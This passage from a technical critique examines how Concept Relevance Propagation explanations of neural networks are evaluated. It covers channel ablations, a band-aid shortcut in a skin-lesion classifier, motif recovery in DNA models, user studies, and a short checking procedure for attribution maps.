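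Removing 14 channels does as much damage as we would expect from removing 58, based on the relevance scores, partly because the channels with negative relevance stay in place. Suppose the positive relevances add up to 30 and the negative ones to −10, for a class score of 20. Even in a linear network, removing channels with a total relevance of 17, or 57% of the positive relevance, lowers the score to 3, a fall of 85%.

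Confidence also falls faster than the score if it is measured as a probability, because the probability depends on the other classes too. If two classes have scores of 10 and 6, the network's confidence in the first is 98%. Lowering its score by 60%, from 10 to 4, reduces the confidence by 88%, to 12%. The smaller number of channels is therefore the number *necessary* for a confident prediction, while the cumulative relevance measures how many contribute to it, so the other 44 can still be relevant.

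The paper compares the ranking only with its reverse, which is a weak control because any ranking with some relation to importance should do better than its reverse. A random order would probably do badly, since 14 of 512 channels chosen at random hold only about 3% of the relevance on average. Ranking by activation or by gradient would be a more demanding comparison, but the experiment includes neither. Dreyer and colleagues did compare rankings in the tests on object detection and segmentation. Activation did worst, but Grad-CAM beat every LRP rule in one of four networks.

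Relevance reaches this layer only through epsilon steps, so with a small ε the channel scores are almost the same as gradient times activation. The experiment therefore supports ranking channels by relevance, but it hardly tests what is specific to LRP and doesn't test the z-plus rule at all.

The results for a middle layer (features.14) do depend on z-plus. There, removing the most relevant channels also lowered confidence substantially, but more slowly, and removing the least relevant ones did damage earlier. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to the simpler features in lower layers, which many classes share and which can partly replace one another. A less accurate ranking would produce the same pattern, and only comparing other rankings in that layer could distinguish the two explanations.

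### What a channel set to zero stands for

Zero is a normal value for a single ReLU channel, since most channels are inactive on most images. But setting twenty channels to zero while the rest respond strongly to a dog may create a combination that never occurred in training. The network's output then reflects both the missing information and the effect of the unfamiliar combination.

The last column of the table shows that a network with 508 of 512 channels switched off still has about 15% of its original confidence in the class. Switching off those channels also removed most of the evidence for competing classes, so a little evidence for "dog" was enough to win. The result therefore doesn't mean that the network normally recognizes a dog with four channels.

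One remedy is to replace the activation with the channel's average over the dataset or its value for another image. This also changes what the test measures. If an eye channel has an activation of 5 for this dog and 2 on average, setting it to zero measures the effect of the whole activation, while setting it to 2 measures only the effect of the amount above average.

Another option is to test in both directions. Besides deleting channels, Dreyer and colleagues start with every channel at zero and restore the most relevant first, which they call concept insertion. Deletion shows which channels the network needs, and insertion shows which are enough by themselves. In the example with the larger of two activations, deleting a lowers the output by only 1 point, but inserting it alone restores all 5. A ranking that does well in both tests is less likely to have succeeded only because of one kind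 of artificial state.

### The band-aid experiment

Besides switching channels off, Achtibat and colleagues changed what a network detected. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish types of skin lesion in photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection, and it reached 82% accuracy on held-out images. Many of the photographs contain colourful band-aids, which have no diagnostic value. For one such photograph, the most relevant channel in the last convolutional layer was 248, whose reference images show band-aids. Channel 12, which responds to yellow, was the most relevant in the first layer.

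To test whether the network really uses band-aids, they inserted one into the activations for 160 images without any. Let Z_m be a layer's activations for such an image, Z_p the activations for a photograph with a band-aid, and M a mask that is 1 where the band-aid is and 0 elsewhere. The new activations are

Z_m(α) = Z_m + α · M · (Z_p − Z_m)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the band-aid gradually replaces what was there. On average, the score for melanocytic nevus, a benign mole, rose the most, and the score for melanoma fell the most. For some images, this changed the predicted class. Doing the same in the first layer and in a middle layer had a similar effect.

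They then did the reverse in 25 photographs with band-aids, replacing the activations at the band-aid with average activations for plain skin. This lowered the score for the benign class and in some cases changed the prediction. A band-aid can therefore make this network less likely to report a melanoma.

The change in relevance is weaker evidence than the change in the scores. The relevance of channel 248 and other band-aid channels rose during insertion and fell during replacement. But insertion copies high activations into these channels, and under most rules relevance is activation multiplied by a factor from the layers above, so some increase would be expected whether or not the relevance scores are accurate.

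The design replaces *all* channels at the chosen positions, so it tests the network's reliance on band-aids without isolating the effect of channel 248. The band-aid also goes into the same position it had in the source photograph, so it can cover part of the lesion, which might lower the melanoma score by itself. Inserting a patch of plain skin at the same position would show how much of the effect comes from covering the lesion. The replacement experiment suggests that covering isn't the whole explanation, because removing a band-aid doesn't hide any part of the lesion.

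Together with the ablations for the watermark and the swimming trunks, this is the paper's best evidence that CRP can lead an investigator to a real dependence. But the evidence comes from a few cases that looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how often a suspicious-looking channel is harmless.

### Ground truth for the maps

None of these experiments tests whether a conditional map marks the right pixels. To test that, we need cases where we know the right pixels independently of the map.

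A common way to test a map is to build a dataset in which a known feature determines the label, then check whether the map highlights that feature. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on the data may not use the feature. If the map misses it, the map may be wrong, or the network may have relied on something else. *AttributionLab* therefore also sets the networks' weights by hand, so that the inputs they use are known in advance.

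Comparing maps with human knowledge has the same flaw. *Less is More* (2024) uses conditional maps from CRP alongside masks of the features that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology considers diagnostic for each bird species. Comparing an explanation with these masks measures how well it matches what experts look for. But a network may recognize a woodpecker by the bark behind it, and an accurate map would then match the masks poorly.

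*CENDRe* (2026) scores location and importance separately for methods that extract concepts from data with known building blocks. The location score is the fraction of a concept's mask that falls on the correct building block, averaged over the dataset. For example, a mask with 6 points inside the block and 2 outside scores 0.75 for that input. The importance score measures whether the importance assigned to the concept matches the block's role in the data. Separate scores help because a combined score would not show whether a map is in the wrong place or in the right place with the wrong weight.

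### Motifs planted in DNA

The simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* meets the requirements for CRP itself, with both a known dataset and a hand-built network. The inputs are random DNA sequences of 512 letters. The study creates 32 motifs, which are eight-letter patterns, and inserts each one into about 30% of the sequences. The network has one filter per motif. Each filter counts the matching letters and subtracts 7, so its activation after ReLU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise.

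The motifs fall into four groups of eight:

| | motif affects the measured response | motif has no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| network uses the filter | real and used | shortcut |
| network ignores the filter | real and unused | null |

The conditional maps, computed with the basic rule and summarized over many sequences, recover the motifs of the filters that are real and used, so they point to the correct letters when the answer is known. However, the values in the maps add up to the wrong total. For a filter with relevance 1, the basic rule gives 1 to each of the eight matching letters and −7 to the bias, so the letters add up to eight times the filter's relevance.

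The shortcut filters have equally clean maps. These maps are also correct, because the network does use the filters and they do detect their motifs. A clean map shows that a filter has a clear pattern, but not whether that pattern matters outside the network. Ranking the filters by relevance doesn't show this either. In one run, five of the eight filters with the highest average relevance were shortcuts. The list described the network correctly, but most of it would have been wrong as a guide to biology.

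To separate the two groups, the study uses its statistical test, CUTTIE. For each group of correlated filters, it predicts both the measured response and the group's scores from the scores of all other filters. If the errors of the two predictions are correlated, the group has information about the response that the other filters lack. A group C in a layer of M filters passes if the larger group that contains it passed and

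p_C · M / |C| ≤ 0.05

where p_C is the p-value and |C| the number of filters in the group. With 16 filters, a single filter needs a p-value of about 0.003 or less.

In 200 repetitions, CUTTIE made a false selection about 5% of the time, as intended. With 2,000 or more sequences, it found nearly all the filters that matched real motifs and that the network used. Ranking filters by relevance selected at least one wrong filter almost every time. But when a shortcut's motif tended to occur together with a real motif that the network ignored, CUTTIE selected the shortcut. The shortcut did then carry information about the response, so selection doesn't prove that a motif causes anything.

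### A trained network and known motifs

The study then applies CRP to a trained convolutional network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. Proteins called transcription factors can bind to accessible DNA and regulate genes, and each factor prefers certain motifs. Biologists have catalogued many of these motifs, so the maps can be compared with an existing reference, which is rarely available for photographs.

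CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 filters in the network's five layers. For each selected filter and cell type, the analysis took the 500 sequences with the highest relevance, computed class-seeded maps and extracted the patterns that recurred in them. A program then searched 1,019 motifs in the JASPAR database for the closest match to each pattern.

First-layer filters matched factors with known roles in the corresponding tissues, such as GATA2 for the endoderm (which forms the gut), TFAP2E for the neural crest and TP73 for the epidermis. The enrichment of SOX-family motifs in neural cell types, and of HOX/CDX and T-box motifs in the posterior mesoderm, also fits known biology. The network was given no information about motifs during training, so this agreement is independent evidence that the maps pick out meaningful parts of the sequence.

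Matching the maps to known motifs is not a strict test of their accuracy. The program reports the best match for each pattern, and with more than a thousand candidates, most patterns will resemble something. The study doesn't report how often the 240 filters that CUTTIE rejected, or maps with shuffled letters, would have matched a plausible motif. It calls the maps descriptive and claims statistical control only for the selection of filters. The examples with named factors also come from the first layer, where a filter's weights apply directly to the DNA letters, so we could read the pattern from the weights without a map.

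The network was also unusually well suited to LRP. Its designers left out max-pooling because it interferes with conservation, and batch normalization because they found it distorted the CRP scores. They used the flat rule in the first layer and the basic rule in all the others. The results therefore support CRP with nearly conserving rules in a small network of about 95,000 parameters, but they don't establish whether maps computed with z-plus in a VGG-16 are equally reliable.

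### Whether explanations help people

In the black-border study, Achtibat and colleagues determined which answers were correct by cropping the border out of each image and measuring the change in the class score. For the network that had learned the shortcut, they kept only images whose score fell by at least 20%, and the average fall was 31.2%. For the other network, they kept only images whose score changed by less than 2%. The participants' answers can therefore be compared with how each network's score changed when the border was removed, without relying on LRP.

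Each method had its own group of 25 crowd workers, and each worker judged seven explanations from each network. CRP's lead in accuracy (80.9%, against 63.7% for Grad-CAM, the next best) was statistically significant. But the task was easier than it would be in practice, because the test left out all images in which the border had a moderate influence. The participants also knew to look for the border's influence, which an investigator usually wouldn't know in advance.

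Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw maps from integrated gradients were the most confident, at 77%, although they did little better than guessing. CRP users were almost as confident, at 76%.

Achtibat and colleagues also noticed that the heatmaps sometimes assigned disproportionate relevance to the border for the network that hardly used it. This directly contradicts the result of intervening on the pixels, and may be one reason people found it harder to rule out the border's influence than to recognize it.

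Earlier studies also found that people learn little from single heatmaps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that LRP maps helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks that could recognize a picture either by its content or by a caption printed on it. People who saw heatmaps identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For pictures of cabs, the content mattered more, but people tended to think the caption did.

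The higher accuracy with CRP suggests that its additional information is useful, but the written labels may account for much of the gain. If a label named the border or something like it, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at any map.

The user study in *FaCT* (2025) has a better design for isolating the effect of the maps. It showed people the ten images that most activated a concept, either with or without maps marking the relevant parts. It used 200 concepts in both versions and 60 more for comparison with another method. The study divided the resulting 460 questions among ten groups so that nobody saw the same concept twice, and it received 38 complete responses. Participants gave their opinions on how interpretable the concepts were, whereas the questions in the CRP study had correct answers. Adding a control of this kind to the border task would show what the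 masked backward pass contributes.

### A short checking procedure

A few extra runs can catch many errors in a particular explanation. Suppose a channel is labeled "red spot", its map marks a bird's head, and we want to know whether to believe the explanation.

1. **Perturb the marked pixels.** Compute the activation-seeded map, blur the tenth of the pixels with the highest relevance, and measure how much the channel's activation falls. Then blur equally large areas elsewhere on the bird. In the small network, the activation-seeded map of h₁ is (2, 1, 0). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers h₁ from 3 to 1, and setting the third to zero leaves it unchanged, as the map predicts. Recolouring the spot instead of blurring it also tests the label.
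2. **Ablate the channel.** Set it to zero, then to its average over the dataset, and record the class score each time. The score before conversion to probabilities is better for this, because it doesn't depend on the other classes. The result should at least agree with the relevance in sign and rough size.
3. **Change the propagation rule.** Recompute the ranking and the map with the gamma rule, or with epsilon in every layer. The details will differ, but a conclusion that depends on one rule, such as which of two channels ranks first, is not safe to report.
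4. **Compare with random channels.** Repeat the first two steps for, say, 20 other channels that are active at the same place in the image. If blurring the marked pixels lowers their activations just as much, the map shows where the bird's head is and little about this channel. If the chosen channel has a larger effect on the score than all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

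If the first check succeeds and the second fails, the most likely explanation is that other channels do the same job. Removing the channel together with those that respond most similarly will usually show whether this is right. If the score now falls clearly, the network does use red spots but doesn't rely on this channel alone. If the score still doesn't fall, the channel detects the spot but this prediction doesn't depend on it. If the second check succeeds and the first fails, the channel matters but the map is misleading, and the channel's label needs to come from other evidence, such as the effect of editing the image.
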